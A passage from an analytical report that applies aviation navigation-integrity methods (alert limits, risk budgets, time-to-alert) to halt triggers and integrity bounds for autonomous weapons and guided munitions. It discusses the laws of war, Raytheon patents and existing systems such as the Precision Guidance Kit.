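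This analysis does not cover the landing itself. According to the guidance in *Annex 10*, a vertical error of more than 10 metres may affect the touchdown and add to the crew's workload, and one of more than 15 metres significantly reduces the safety margin in some configurations. A limit above 10 metres therefore requires more evidence. One accepted way to provide it is to show that 95 per cent of fault-free errors are below 4 metres, that a fault-free error exceeds 10 metres less than once in ten million approaches, and that the probability of a fault occurring, escaping the monitors and causing an error above 15 metres is below 10⁻⁵.

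The 35-metre alert limit is safe largely because it is used with several tighter limits, an independent altimeter and a pilot who looks out of the window for the last 200 feet. A weapons designer who borrowed only the 35-metre limit would leave out these safeguards.

### Deriving the permitted risk

An engineer setting a risk budget from scratch starts with an accident rate that society accepts. Suppose, with invented figures, that society accepts one fatal accident in ten million landings, and that navigation may account for a tenth of them. Navigation's share is then 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per approach. If an unwarned error beyond the alert limit leads to a crash only one time in twenty, because the pilot usually sees the runway in time, the permitted probability of such an error is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. Each step needs its own evidence, and the one-in-twenty figure is usually the hardest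 to justify.

For approaches, ICAO simplified the task by choosing integrity figures consistent with those for ILS, which was already in service around the world. For en-route flight, it set stricter requirements for satellites than for older radio beacons, because one satellite fault can mislead aircraft over a large area at once.

The permitted risk also depends on how severe the outcome is. For large aircraft, regulators commonly allow a probability per flight hour of up to 10⁻⁵ for a "major" failure, 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one. The ARAIM Technical Subgroup explains that hazardously misleading information counts as major under RAIM but as hazardous under Advanced RAIM, because the latter provides vertical guidance. For landings in very poor visibility, the *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report* uses a target of 10⁻⁹ per landing.

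Designers then divide the permitted risk among the possible causes. The subgroup works with a total of 10⁻⁷, half of what *Annex 10* allows for an approach. A fault that affects a whole constellation fits within that total if its probability is 10⁻⁸. If its probability is 10⁻⁴, the value assumed in the Hong Kong tests, the receiver has to detect such faults itself, which requires a second constellation for comparison.

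A risk budget is easy to divide incorrectly. In the fault tree of the poor-visibility assessment, the engineers compared the probability of each cause with 10⁻⁹ but did not add the probabilities together, reasoning that the causes were independent. The probabilities of independent causes still add up. If ten such causes each have a probability of 10⁻⁹, the probability that at least one occurs is almost exactly 10⁻⁸, ten times the target. A weapon's risk budget would also need to add the probabilities of all the weapon's causes of failure.

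### The continuity budget

ICAO based the continuity requirements on the consequences of losing the service. For a single aircraft en route, the maximum allowed probability of loss is 10⁻⁴ per hour. In dense traffic one failure affects many aircraft, so the limit falls to around 10⁻⁶ where controllers can still keep them apart by other means, and to 10⁻⁸ where everyone relies heavily on the satellites.

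A pilot who loses the signal on an approach usually only has to climb away, as pilots already do whenever they reach the decision altitude without seeing the runway. The permitted interruption risk of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds comes to 8 × 10⁻⁵ over a 150-second approach, or one interruption in 12,500 approaches. Aviation therefore tolerates 400 interruptions for every unwarned error.

The integrity requirement applies to each landing separately. If the risk on a particular approach is known to be too high, the crew should not fly it, even if the average risk is low. The continuity requirement for approaches is an average over time, and a given approach may exceed it without becoming unsafe. *Annex 10* mentions a safety assessment of one system which concluded that, in certain circumstances, continuing the service was safer than withholding it. Halting is the cautious choice only if what follows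 is less dangerous than carrying on.

### Per approach, per hour, per bus

A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach allows an average of two unwarned errors over ten million approaches. A permitted risk of 10⁻³ per engagement for a weapon is five thousand times higher, but it allows an average of only one wrong strike over a thousand engagements. In any particular thousand engagements, the chance of no wrong strike would be about 37 per cent, and the chance of three or more about 8 per cent.

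Comparing totals still understates the weapon's risk relative to navigation, because an unwarned navigation error may not cause a crash, whereas a wrong strike is itself the harm. The total also grows with use. If the weapon became cheap enough for a hundred thousand engagements, the same limit of 10⁻³ per engagement would allow a hundred wrong strikes.

Longer operations need lower risks per hour. *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026), a summary by Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF), includes an example of an approach among obstacles with a primary guidance system and a secondary one as backup. If the aircraft spends 90 seconds among the obstacles instead of the 60 allowed for in the basic case, the mean time between outages must rise to 6,000 hours for the primary system or to 2,250 hours for the secondary. By the same logic, a munition that searches for a day needs a much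 lower hourly risk than one that flies for two minutes.

A weapon's test results may come in yet another unit. Charles Trumbull's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes an imaginary drone that circles over an area and attacks enemy armoured vehicles. It identifies them with 99 per cent accuracy, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If those mistakes are independent, a drone that passes seven buses before it finds its first tank has a 52 per cent chance of attacking a bus. If it passes none, the chance is zero. To compare "one in ten buses" with a permitted risk per engagement, a planner has to estimate how many buses the drone will meet.

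### What the law asks of an attacker

Aviation took its numbers from obstacles, accident rates and an older system that people already trusted. For a weapon, the natural place to look is the law of armed conflict, especially the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to that treaty, but Trumbull notes that customary law still binds the country to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

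Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This duty to cancel or suspend is the closest the treaty comes to a halt trigger. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must also presume that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not in military use.

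None of these articles gives a probability. As Trumbull points out, the law does not require absolute certainty either. It requires reasonable assessments in good faith, based on what the attacker knows or should know at the time. These duties fall on people, who cannot delegate them to a machine. The duty to cancel an attack is therefore hard to carry out when a weapon has lost contact with its operator, because nothing can "become apparent" to someone who receives no data. A halt trigger may then be the only way to act on that duty, and the person who sets it needs to know how much doubt should stop the weapon.

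Governments have described the required certainty in words rather than numbers. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption in Article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. American rules of engagement for Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military one. President Obama's 2013 policy for strikes outside areas of active hostilities required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be killed or injured. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Near certainty is evidently stricter than reasonable certainty, but an engineer could not tell from the wording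 whether either means 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent.

Methods for estimating collateral damage do use figures. In a 2011 account of American practice, the legal scholar Gregory McNeal described a procedure meant to keep the probability of collateral damage in planned strikes below 10 per cent. The procedure assumes that the planners have identified the target correctly and that the weapon works, so it cannot provide a budget for either failure. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has described a threshold of about 30 expected civilian deaths, above which a strike needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. Whether the strike was lawful was a separate question.

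### The UN talks at the end of 2026

International talks have not produced a figure either. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing humanitarian law covers such weapons.

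Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. A tally by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests broad backing, although JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The conference agreed that government experts should draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

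The public dispute was about legal form, so the experts could still discuss error rates. They could also reduce the risk without mentioning a probability. Trumbull cites an earlier ICRC proposal to limit how long, over what area and on what scale such weapons may operate. These limits restrict exposure, since a drone allowed to search open desert for twenty minutes will encounter fewer buses than one allowed to search a town all day.

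### Should states put a number on it?

Trials can test a rule that states a number. If the rule permits one wrong strike in a thousand engagements, trials can show that a weapon fails to meet it, though the trials may need to be very large. The Pentagon's directive uses the phrase "sufficient confidence", which no trial can refute. With a number, buyers could also compare two weapons against the same figure, and reviewers could count the errors after a campaign. If policymakers don't choose the threshold for a halt trigger, a programmer will, and few people outside the company may ever learn what it is.

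Many lawyers would reply that the rules call for judgment in context. Trumbull, for example, finds his drone's confusion of buses with armoured vehicles legally problematic at first sight, since destroying one armoured vehicle is a modest gain. But he considers its use much less of a legal problem if it flies at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, stays at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses park, and carries a smaller warhead near civilians. These measures don't change how often the drone confuses the two, so a single error rate would not reflect the difference they make.

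ICAO's table sets figures by operation rather than by aircraft type. A military table could do the same, with one row for night missions in open country and a stricter one for towns by day. This would help only up to a point, because aviation has a few standard operations that crews repeat millions of times, whereas battles differ in ways that no list of mission types would capture. The law also requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which can change within the hour and has no agreed unit.

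The other main worry is that a permitted error rate becomes a quota. A commander whose unit had fought 900 engagements without a wrong strike might feel entitled to take a chance on the next one, and a manufacturer would have little reason to improve a weapon that already met the figure. The risk would also fall on civilians near a battle, who, unlike airline passengers, cannot choose to avoid it and often get no benefit in return.

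Aviation offers a good answer to the commander. Its integrity requirement applies to each landing, so a crew that knows the risk is too high on this approach cannot offset it with a safe record on earlier ones. Similarly, a weapons rule could make the figure a condition for fielding the weapon, while the duties in Articles 50, 52 and 57 would still apply in full to every engagement. The manufacturer's incentive is a smaller problem, because a regulator can tighten the figure as the technology improves. The point about consent is harder to answer. It is an objection to any accepted rate of wrong strikes, but it is at least as strong an objection to a weapon whose rate nobody has stated or measured.

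The case for a number is therefore strongest when it is a limit that a weapon must stay within before anyone considers the context of a particular attack. It would fail as a substitute for the legal test, because good test statistics do not remove an attacker's doubt about the object in front of the weapon.

### A second budget, for false halts

A limit on wrong strikes would need to be paired with a limit on false halts. Soldiers whose weapons often stopped for no reason would be tempted to disable the halt trigger, or to send two weapons where one would do. Either response could kill more civilians than the trigger saves.

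The two budgets also interact. In the example with four sensors, a false-alert allowance of 10⁻⁵ gave a threshold of 6.80 metres and a protection level of 14.9 metres. If the designer raises the allowance to 10⁻² and the weapon performs the check once per engagement, the threshold falls to 4.36 metres and the protection level to about 13.5 metres, while the permitted risk of an unwarned error stays at 10⁻⁷. With an alert limit of 14 metres, only the second design could engage, and it would halt needlessly about ten times in a thousand engagements.

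Whether ten is too many depends on what happens after a halt. For a drone that can circle and try again, a false halt resembles a missed approach, and one in a hundred may be tolerable. An interceptor fired at an incoming missile gets no second attempt, so a false halt could kill the people the interceptor is meant to protect. Its designer would need better sensors, or more of them, to meet a far stricter limit on false halts without loosening the limit on wrong strikes.

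## Aim point: the aviation scheme applied to where a munition lands

In May 2003 three engineers at Raytheon, the American company that built WAAS, applied for patents on a way to use the aviation scheme with bombs and missiles. *Method for providing integrity bounding of weapons* (McKendree, Britigan and Habereder, 2004, US patent 6,796,213) explains how a planner can choose a weapon when people or buildings that it must not hit are near the target. Raytheon's companion patent, *Munition with integrity gated go/no-go decision*, describes a munition that checks itself on the way to the target and aborts if the check fails. This work is the clearest known transfer of integrity monitoring to weapons.

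Armed forces usually state a munition's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the rounds land. If the CEP is 10 metres, the worst rounds could land 30 metres or 3 kilometres from the aim point. Raytheon therefore separates weapon accuracy, "a calculated confidence that an intended engagement will occur", from weapon integrity, the same kind of confidence that an unintended engagement will not occur.

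### Integrity bound, alert limit and effect distance

The integrity bound is a zone around the aim point, and the munition has no more than a stated small probability of striking outside it. It corresponds to the protection level in aviation. One munition has several bounds, one for each integrity level. Raytheon's illustrative figures are 20 metres at a level of 0.999, 33 metres at 0.9999 and 65 metres at 0.99999. A level of 0.999 means that at most one munition in a thousand strikes outside the bound. One passage in the companion patent gives this as one per cent, which is ten times too high.

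The menu shows why a planner cannot work out integrity from accuracy. If misses followed a normal curve in both directions, a bound of 20 metres at 0.999 would imply a CEP of about 6 metres, and the next two bounds would be 23 and 26 metres. Raytheon gives 33 and 65 metres for those two bounds. These figures are only examples, but the faster growth is realistic, because very large misses usually come from a failure such as a stuck fin. The scatter of working rounds cannot be used to estimate how often fins stick.

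To use the menu, a planner first finds the allowable engagement zone, which extends from the aim point to the nearest person or building that must not be harmed. The planner then subtracts the weapon's effect distance, which is how far from the point of impact it could still do harm, to get the alert limit. The weapon is suitable if its integrity bound, at the required level, is no larger than that limit.

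Suppose a school stands 100 metres from the aim point and the warhead could damage it from 60 metres (both figures are invented). The alert limit is the remaining 40 metres, so the munition on the menu qualifies at 0.9999 but not at 0.99999. With a smaller warhead that is dangerous only within 30 metres, the limit rises to 70 metres and the same munition qualifies at 0.99999. The permitted risk to the school falls tenfold without any improvement in guidance. The effect distance also depends on what needs protection, since a bunker can withstand a closer explosion than an open vehicle. The calculation protects the school only if the planner knows it is there or allows for the possibility.

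An aircraft's receiver computes its protection level in flight from the satellites it can see, whereas McKendree and colleagues calculate the integrity bound beforehand from trials, simulations and models. The munition then checks in flight whether it is still performing as that calculation assumed, for example whether its guidance is working, whether it is on the planned path and whether the projected uncertainty of its impact point fits within the required zone. The last check is the closest to aviation's comparison of a protection level with an alert limit.

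The other difference is who sets the permitted risk. ICAO fixes it for each operation, and an airline cannot relax it. McKendree and colleagues let the planner accept a looser integrity level if no munition meets the stricter one, and Raytheon's munition could receive a message in flight lowering the level from 0.9999 to 0.999. That message would make an attack possible by permitting ten times the risk to anyone nearby. A rule on halting would need to specify who may send such a message. Neither patent sets a limit on false halts.

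### The munition's fault tree

McKendree and colleagues derive the integrity bound from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Here, the accident is a strike on something the attacker meant to avoid, and its permitted probability is 1 in 1,000. Any of three failures could cause it. McKendree and colleagues assume that all three are equally easy to avoid, so they allot each a third of that probability.

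| Branch | Budget | Failures within the branch |
|---|---|---|
| The attack does not match the plan | 1/3000 | Faulty release (1/9000), map error (1/9000), target reported in the wrong place or since moved (1/9000) |
| The munition strikes outside the alert limit | 1/3000 | A steering, guidance or sensor failure (1/55) together with a failure of the go/no-go check (1/55) |
| The munition strikes inside the limit, but its effects reach too far | 1/3000 | A larger blast or wider scatter than expected, or a protected target that is easier to damage |

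When any one of several failures can cause the event above them, engineers join the failures with an OR gate and add their probabilities. The middle branch has an AND gate because the munition strikes outside the limit only if it goes astray and the check then fails to stop it. The probability of both happening is 1/55 times 1/55, or about 1/3000.

The AND gate makes the design's reliability requirements much easier to meet. Without a check, the steering, guidance and sensors together would be allowed to fail in only one engagement in 3,000. With the check, they are allowed to fail in one in 55, which Raytheon's engineers divide into 1/330 for steering, 1/165 for guidance and 1/110 for sensors.

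These rates are targets, not trial results. McKendree and colleagues tell the designer to start with numbers that "seem reasonable" and adjust them later. They also divide the budget inconsistently. Among steering, guidance and sensors, they sensibly give the largest allowance to the failure that is hardest to avoid. But they assume a faulty release is twice as hard to avoid as an error in the zone, and therefore give it half the allowance.

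### When the check fails along with the guidance

Multiplying 1/55 by 1/55 is correct only if the check is no more likely to fail when the munition has gone astray than at any other time. If the guidance and the check use the same sensors, one fault can disable both.

Suppose that a tenth of the failures on the guidance side also blind the check, and that in the remaining nine tenths it fails one time in 55 as planned. The probability of the branch is then

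1/55 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/55) ≈ 0.0021

or about 1 in 470. That is more than six times the branch's allowance and twice the budget for the entire tree. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares, with the other two branches still at 1/3000 each.

| Share of guidance-side failures that blind the check | Strike outside the alert limit | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
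| 1% | 1 in 1,950 | 1 in 850 |
| 5% | 1 in 810 | 1 in 530 |
| 10% | 1 in 470 | 1 in 360 |
| 50% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 100 |

Improving the check would hardly help. Even if it caught every failure that left its sensors intact, the tenth of failures that also affect those sensors would keep the branch at about 1 in 550. To get back to 1 in 3,000, the designer would have to separate the check's sensors from those used for guidance or make failures on the guidance side more than six times rarer.

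A shared tenth is quite plausible. Sensor failures account for half of the 1/55, so the shared portion would reach a tenth if one sensor failure in five also kept the check from detecting the error. If the munition's GPS position is wrong by 80 metres, the guidance steers by that position, the fins respond correctly, and the munition appears to be exactly on its planned path. Only a comparison with a source unaffected by the fault would reveal the error. Raytheon allows the check to use data from the guidance system, separate sensors, or both. McKendree and colleagues list reflected signals and changes in air temperature, pressure and humidity among the causes of both failed checks and GPS position errors.

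Some shared failures are harmless, though. If the GPS signal disappears, the munition can detect the loss and abort. A jammed fin pushes the munition off its path, which healthy sensors will show. The dangerous failures produce a position that is wrong but looks normal. Raytheon's engineers recommend a separate component to disarm the munition in case the guidance system is at fault, but they do not insist on the same separation for the sensors.

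The patents also call their tree simplified and refer readers to ARP4761, a guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft. Its methods include searching for common causes to test whether the events under an AND gate are independent. A designer who followed the guideline properly would probably find the problem, but would then need a figure for the shared failures, which the patents do not provide.

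RAIM checks the position using the same satellites that produce it, so the protection level equation weighs each fault separately by how likely it is to mislead the user without an alarm.

The munition's tree could likewise show a designer which failures contribute most to the risk. Suppose the check misses one steering failure in 1,000, one guidance failure in 100 and one sensor failure in five. At Raytheon's failure rates, the branch's total probability of an undetected failure would be about 1 in 530, with sensor failures making up 97 per cent of it. Further work on detecting steering failures would then be wasted.

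### From failure rates to metres

The planner needs a distance, so McKendree and colleagues convert the tree's probabilities into metres. For each failure at the bottom of the tree, they find the error that it exceeds only at its allotted rate. This might be 10 metres for the guidance system and 30 metres for an unexpectedly large weapon effect. In the simplest version of the method, they add the distances for all the failures, and if these total 60 metres, that is the integrity bound at 1 in 1,000.

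Adding the distances is cautious because it assumes that every error reaches its limit at once and in the same direction. A more refined version convolves the errors' full probability distributions, which is the standard way to find the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. This gives a smaller bound but assumes independence a second time.

If two normally distributed errors along a line each exceed 10 metres once in 2,000 times, adding their bounds gives a combined bound of 20 metres at 1 in 1,000. Convolving the distributions, which assumes the errors are independent, gives 13.4 metres at the same probability. If the errors have the same cause and always move together, the correct figure is 18.9 metres, which is within the 20-metre bound but more than 5 metres above the one from convolution.

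Neither version fits every failure in the tree. The engineers also ask for an error size for the go/no-go check, but a wrong decision to continue can't be measured as a distance. It lets through some other error, which could be any size.

### What the check cannot catch

The go/no-go check protects only the middle branch. Map errors and wrongly reported or moving targets belong to the first branch, where each has an allowance of 1 in 9,000 and there is no AND gate. If a soldier reports the target 200 metres from its true position, a working munition will fly to the reported point and pass every test. Two thirds of the risk budget therefore depends on events outside the munition or after its last decision.

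Target movement is particularly hard to budget for. A manufacturer can measure how often a fin sticks, but whether a parked vehicle is still there when the munition lands depends on its driver and on how old the report of its position is. Any allowance would have to be specific to the mission, so the integrity level printed on a menu cannot depend on the munition alone.

No part of the tree covers an object that the attacker has misidentified. If the attacker mistakes a bus for a tank, a munition that hits the bus exactly on the aim point is still within its integrity bound. One node concerns a protected target inside the permitted zone, and its name could include this case. But the only causes McKendree and colleagues list under that node are a map error and a target location error, both of which are mistakes about where something is. They mention elsewhere that decoys can confuse munitions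 with a camera or infrared seeker, but they do not include this in the tree.

### Evidence of use

A patent shows that the examiners considered an idea new, but the inventor need not have built it. The Raytheon patents mention three existing weapons as examples of suitable munitions: the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM, a bomb guided by GPS and inertial sensors), the Joint Standoff Weapon and the Tomahawk cruise missile. This isn't evidence that any of them contains the check. Patent Leaderboard's *John D. Britigan* lists four patents granted to the team between 2004 and 2008, so Raytheon evidently thought the idea worth protecting.

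If the armed forces had adopted the scheme, their published requirements might include an integrity figure. A table of military needs in the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) has columns for integrity and the time allowed for an alarm. Landing an aircraft on a ship required an integrity of 0.999 and an alarm within 6 or 10 seconds, depending on the type of approach. For precision-guided munitions, the table gives an accuracy of 3 metres CEP but lists integrity and alarm time as "not specified". It does the same for close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies close to friendly troops.

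Little had changed by the time Raytheon's engineers filed their applications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *2003 CJCS Master Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Plan* (2003), issued less than two months earlier, listed integrity as a feature of an ideal system but set no integrity figure for weapons. Apart from one Army requirement, it identified no operational need for WAAS, whose warnings Raytheon proposed to use in its munition. The planners warned that such civilian systems might not be reliable in a conflict.

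The Defense Science Board's *The Future of the Global Positioning System* (2005), published two years later, lists four issues to resolve before a new small bomb could strike within 2 metres of its target: continuous GPS reception on the aircraft, the handover of position data to the bomb, resistance to jamming, and a target location error below 1 metre. All four concern whether the bomb will hit, and the list does not include a bound on how far it might miss.

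The Pentagon requires integrity monitoring when its aircraft share airspace with airliners. The Department of Defense's *MSO-C145, Airborne Navigation Sensors Using the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2010) is deliberately similar to the civil standard and requires receivers to detect and exclude faults with the help of a barometric altimeter. It covers aircraft navigation from ocean crossings to non-precision approaches, and it forbids using WAAS-type signals when the receiver is in its encrypted military mode. The performance standard for the military signal, *Global Positioning System* (2007), is not a substitute because it excludes receiver faults, reflected signals and operator error.

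Weapon requirements are often secret, so the lack of a published figure is weak evidence that none exists. A Department of Defense instruction calls for procedures to assess the "integrity level(s)" of positioning devices, and some of the results may be confidential.

The Precision Guidance Kit, which is in service and made by Alliant Techsystems, has a halt trigger roughly like the one Raytheon describes. The kit is a fuze with small fins that uses GPS to steer an ordinary artillery shell. According to the U.S. Army, the fuze arms about five seconds before impact only if the shell is predicted to land within 150 metres of the target. Otherwise, the shell falls without exploding. Stars and Stripes' *GPS-guided artillery shoot at Grafenwöhr draws international interest* quotes a later programme manager describing the same feature.

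The Army gives the kit's accuracy as better than 50 metres CEP. At exactly 50 metres, and with normally distributed misses, about one shell in 500 would miss by more than 150 metres. Ordinary shells at maximum range have a CEP of 267 metres, and by the same calculation four out of five would miss by more than 150 metres. The trigger therefore matters most when the steering has failed and the shell falls much like an ordinary one.

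The kit's 150 metres serve as an alert limit, but the public descriptions contain no counterpart to the protection level. The fuze checks whether its predicted impact point is within that distance of the target. If it leaves no margin for error in the prediction, a shell with a wrong GPS position could arm itself far from the target. The requirement that the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, published for the kit is again for accuracy, 50 metres CEP, and does not limit how often a shell may explode outside the 150-metre circle.

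*JDAM Launch Acceptable Regions for R2507* (2015), from the Marine Corps air station at Yuma, sets a containment rule for JDAM on a training range in California. The danger zone around each target must have a 99.9999 per cent probability of containing the bomb and its hazardous fragments, and must lie wholly inside the range. This is in effect an integrity bound that includes the effect distance. Its permitted risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is a thousand times lower than the 1 in 1,000 in Raytheon's fault tree. Range staff enforce the rule before release by restricting the aircraft's height, speed, direction and distance from the target, so the rule does not require the bomb to halt itself.

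The Yuma rules also cover the part of the tree that an onboard check cannot test. At least three independent checks must confirm the targeting before anyone releases a bomb. If each check missed one wrong coordinate in a hundred, all three would miss only one in a million. As with the AND gate, that holds only if the checks really are independent. Three people who compare the bomb's settings with the same mistyped list will all approve the wrong target.

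## Time-to-alert: warning before the point of no return

An onboard check is useless if it finds a fault only after the munition has hit the ground. Aviation guards against late warnings by setting a time-to-alert, the longest permitted delay between the error passing the alert limit and the warning reaching the user.

The time-to-alert starts when the error passes the alert limit, which may be long after the fault began. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* describes two GPS faults in which a satellite's clock error grew by about a metre a minute for roughly an hour. If an aircraft's vertical error grew at that rate, it would take 35 minutes to pass a 35-metre alert limit, and the monitors would have those 35 minutes plus the time-to-alert to detect the fault. If a fault makes the position jump past the limit, they have only the time-to-alert. If an error exceeds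 the limit for three seconds and then falls back, a system with a six-second time-to-alert has met its requirement even without a warning.

ICAO sets the time-to-alert by phase of flight. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations* (2020) reproduces ICAO's values, and *Advanced RAIM* gives the value for LPV-200.

| Operation | Time-to-alert |
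|---|---|
| En-route | 5 minutes |
| En-route, near airports | 15 seconds |
| Non-precision approach | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, level I | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, level II | 6 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 6 seconds |
| LPV-200 | 6 seconds |

Five minutes is tolerable en route because the aircraft is far from the ground and controllers keep other traffic well away. On a three-degree approach at 70 metres per second, an aircraft descends about 22 metres in six seconds, more than a third of the 60-metre height at which the pilot must see the runway or climb away.

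### What uses up six seconds

Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, in *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, break down the six-second delay allowed for EGNOS, Europe's counterpart to WAAS, into 5.2 seconds for the system and 0.8 for the aircraft display. They measure the delay from when the error exceeds the protection level rather than the alert limit, which suits a service whose users have different alert limits.

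EGNOS ground stations measure the satellites once a second, so up to a second can pass before they observe a fault. They send the data to a central facility, which has 0.75 seconds to check it and build a message. Messages go out only on the whole second, which can add up to another second. Each message takes a second to transmit, and a receiver cannot use it until all of it has arrived. In the worst case, the two waits and the transmission take up 3 of the 5.2 seconds.

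Measuring and sending alerts more promptly therefore saves more time than speeding up the computers. Measuring four times a second would cut the first wait to 0.25 seconds, and sending a short alert message as soon as it is ready would cut the final two-second stage to half a second. With quicker processing and data links too, Renazé and colleagues expect a total of about 2.5 seconds, but receivers would need a new standard. Renazé and colleagues expect about 4 seconds under the existing one.

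A weapon that checks itself needs no ground station or broadcast, but it still has to wait for its next measurement and do the calculation. Designers may also add a filter to prevent false alarms. A filter that requires three bad readings in a row, at one reading per second, adds two seconds to the delay.

### Halting in time

A warning within six seconds is useful to a pilot, who can climb away and continue on other instruments. The time-to-alert ends when the warning reaches the user, so it does not include the time the pilot needs to react and climb.

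For a weapon, the halt itself has to be part of the calculation:

detection time + halting time < time left before the point of no return

The time left runs from the moment the error passes the alert limit to the point of no return, the last moment at which the engagement can still be prevented. Detection time starts at the same moment and lasts until the weapon's computer decides to halt. Halting time runs from that decision until the halt is complete. Some engineers use "point of no return" for the last moment at which a *command* to halt can succeed. That definition already accounts for the halting time, so adding it again would count it twice.

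The same delay covers very different distances at different speeds:

| Speed | Example | Distance in 6 seconds | Time to cover 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s | Slow loitering munition, a drone that circles before it attacks | 240 m | 25 s |
| 70 m/s | Airliner on approach | 420 m | 14 s |
| 250 m/s | Fast glide bomb or cruise missile | 1,500 m | 4 s |

Suppose a munition's position error passes the alert limit one kilometre before the point of no return. Detecting the error takes two seconds and steering to a safe place takes five. The slow munition, flying at 40 metres per second, has 25 seconds to do both, which is enough. The fast one, at 250 metres per second, has only 4, so it will strike. If it could disarm its warhead in half a second instead of steering away, it would need 2.5 seconds and could halt in time. The Pentagon's directive also allows the alternative of asking an operator,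 which is realistic for the slow munition but hardly for the fast one.

A weapon also cannot rely on aviation's allowance for short errors. A two-second error usually does an aircraft no harm, because the flight continues and the position recovers. If the final decision to engage falls within those two seconds, it cannot be corrected later.

### The seconds after the last check

No check can stop a fault that begins after the final one. Suppose guidance faults occur at a rate of 10⁻² per hour, an invented figure, and the last check comes five seconds before impact, which is about when the fuze of the Precision Guidance Kit arms. The probability of a fault in that interval is

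10⁻² × 5/3600 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

This is small compared with a permitted risk of 1 in 1,000. But the strictest level Raytheon lists, 0.99999, permits a total risk of only 10⁻⁵, and the risk from these five seconds alone would exceed that. If the check also needs two seconds to detect a fault, it will miss faults that begin in the two seconds before it, which raises the unguarded time to seven seconds and the probability to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

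The estimate is pessimistic in that it counts every fault as a wrong strike, although a fault one second before impact has little time to push a munition off course. It may also understate the fault rate, because an enemy is most likely to jam near the target. A later check reduces the exposure but leaves less time to halt, so it requires a quicker way of halting.

### Raytheon's decision points

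Raytheon's patent on a munition that checks itself, US 7,367,525, puts the final check on or before the point of no return. Earlier checks can run continuously, at fixed intervals, or whenever something happens that calls for one, such as the loss of GPS. The patent lists several points at which a major decision may fall due, and they correspond to different ways of halting:

| Way of halting | Latest point at which it works |
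|---|---|
| Keep the munition on the aircraft or launcher | Release or launch |
| Divert to a safe location | The last point from which the munition can safely reach that location |
| Self-destruct | The height below which fragments would hit the ground before air resistance had slowed them to their terminal velocity, or below which too much of the blast would reach the ground |
| Let the munition hit the ground without its planned air burst | The height of the planned burst |

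A munition can also disarm its warhead, or leave it unarmed.

None of these outcomes is as safe as a pilot's climb away from the runway. Diverting requires working fins and a trustworthy position, which the munition may have lost. A disarmed 500-pound bomb that lands at 250 metres per second still carries as much energy as about 1.7 kilograms of TNT, and it may leave live explosive on the ground. Self-destruction scatters fragments over anyone below. The planner therefore has to choose a safe state that suits both the place and the weapon, and check that the munition can still reach that state with the faults that would trigger a halt.

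A failed check doesn't always end the attack. If a later decision point remains and the fault does not compromise it, the result is "wait for a later decision point". Raytheon's example is a munition that loses GPS to jamming but can still navigate for a while with its inertial sensors. It may continue to the last point from which those sensors could reliably guide it to the safe location. If the jamming hasn't stopped by then, the munition aborts.

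In an invented example, the bound on a munition's position error is 10 metres when it loses GPS and grows by 1 metre per second after that. The safe location is a field where an error of up to 100 metres is safe, so the munition must arrive within 90 seconds of losing GPS. If the diversion takes 40 seconds, the munition can wait up to 50 seconds for GPS to return before it must divert.

Waiting avoids many needless aborts, but the patent's procedure has a weakness. If a check fails with time remaining, the munition repeats it, and the attack goes ahead if the last check passes, however many failed before it. A munition that has had the wrong position for a whole minute could therefore engage because of one good reading at the end.

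### Rockets that disappear from tracking

American rules for commercial rocket launches contain a working trigger for halting a flight when information is missing. When a rocket becomes dangerous, the operator must abort the flight, for example by shutting down the engines or destroying the rocket. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines an abort as "a controlled ending to vehicle flight".

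The difficult case is a rocket whose tracking data stop arriving. It may be flying normally with a broken data link, have already broken up, or have turned towards a town. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, points out that nobody can tell at the time which of these is true. Destroying a healthy rocket also endangers ships and aircraft, even over the open ocean.

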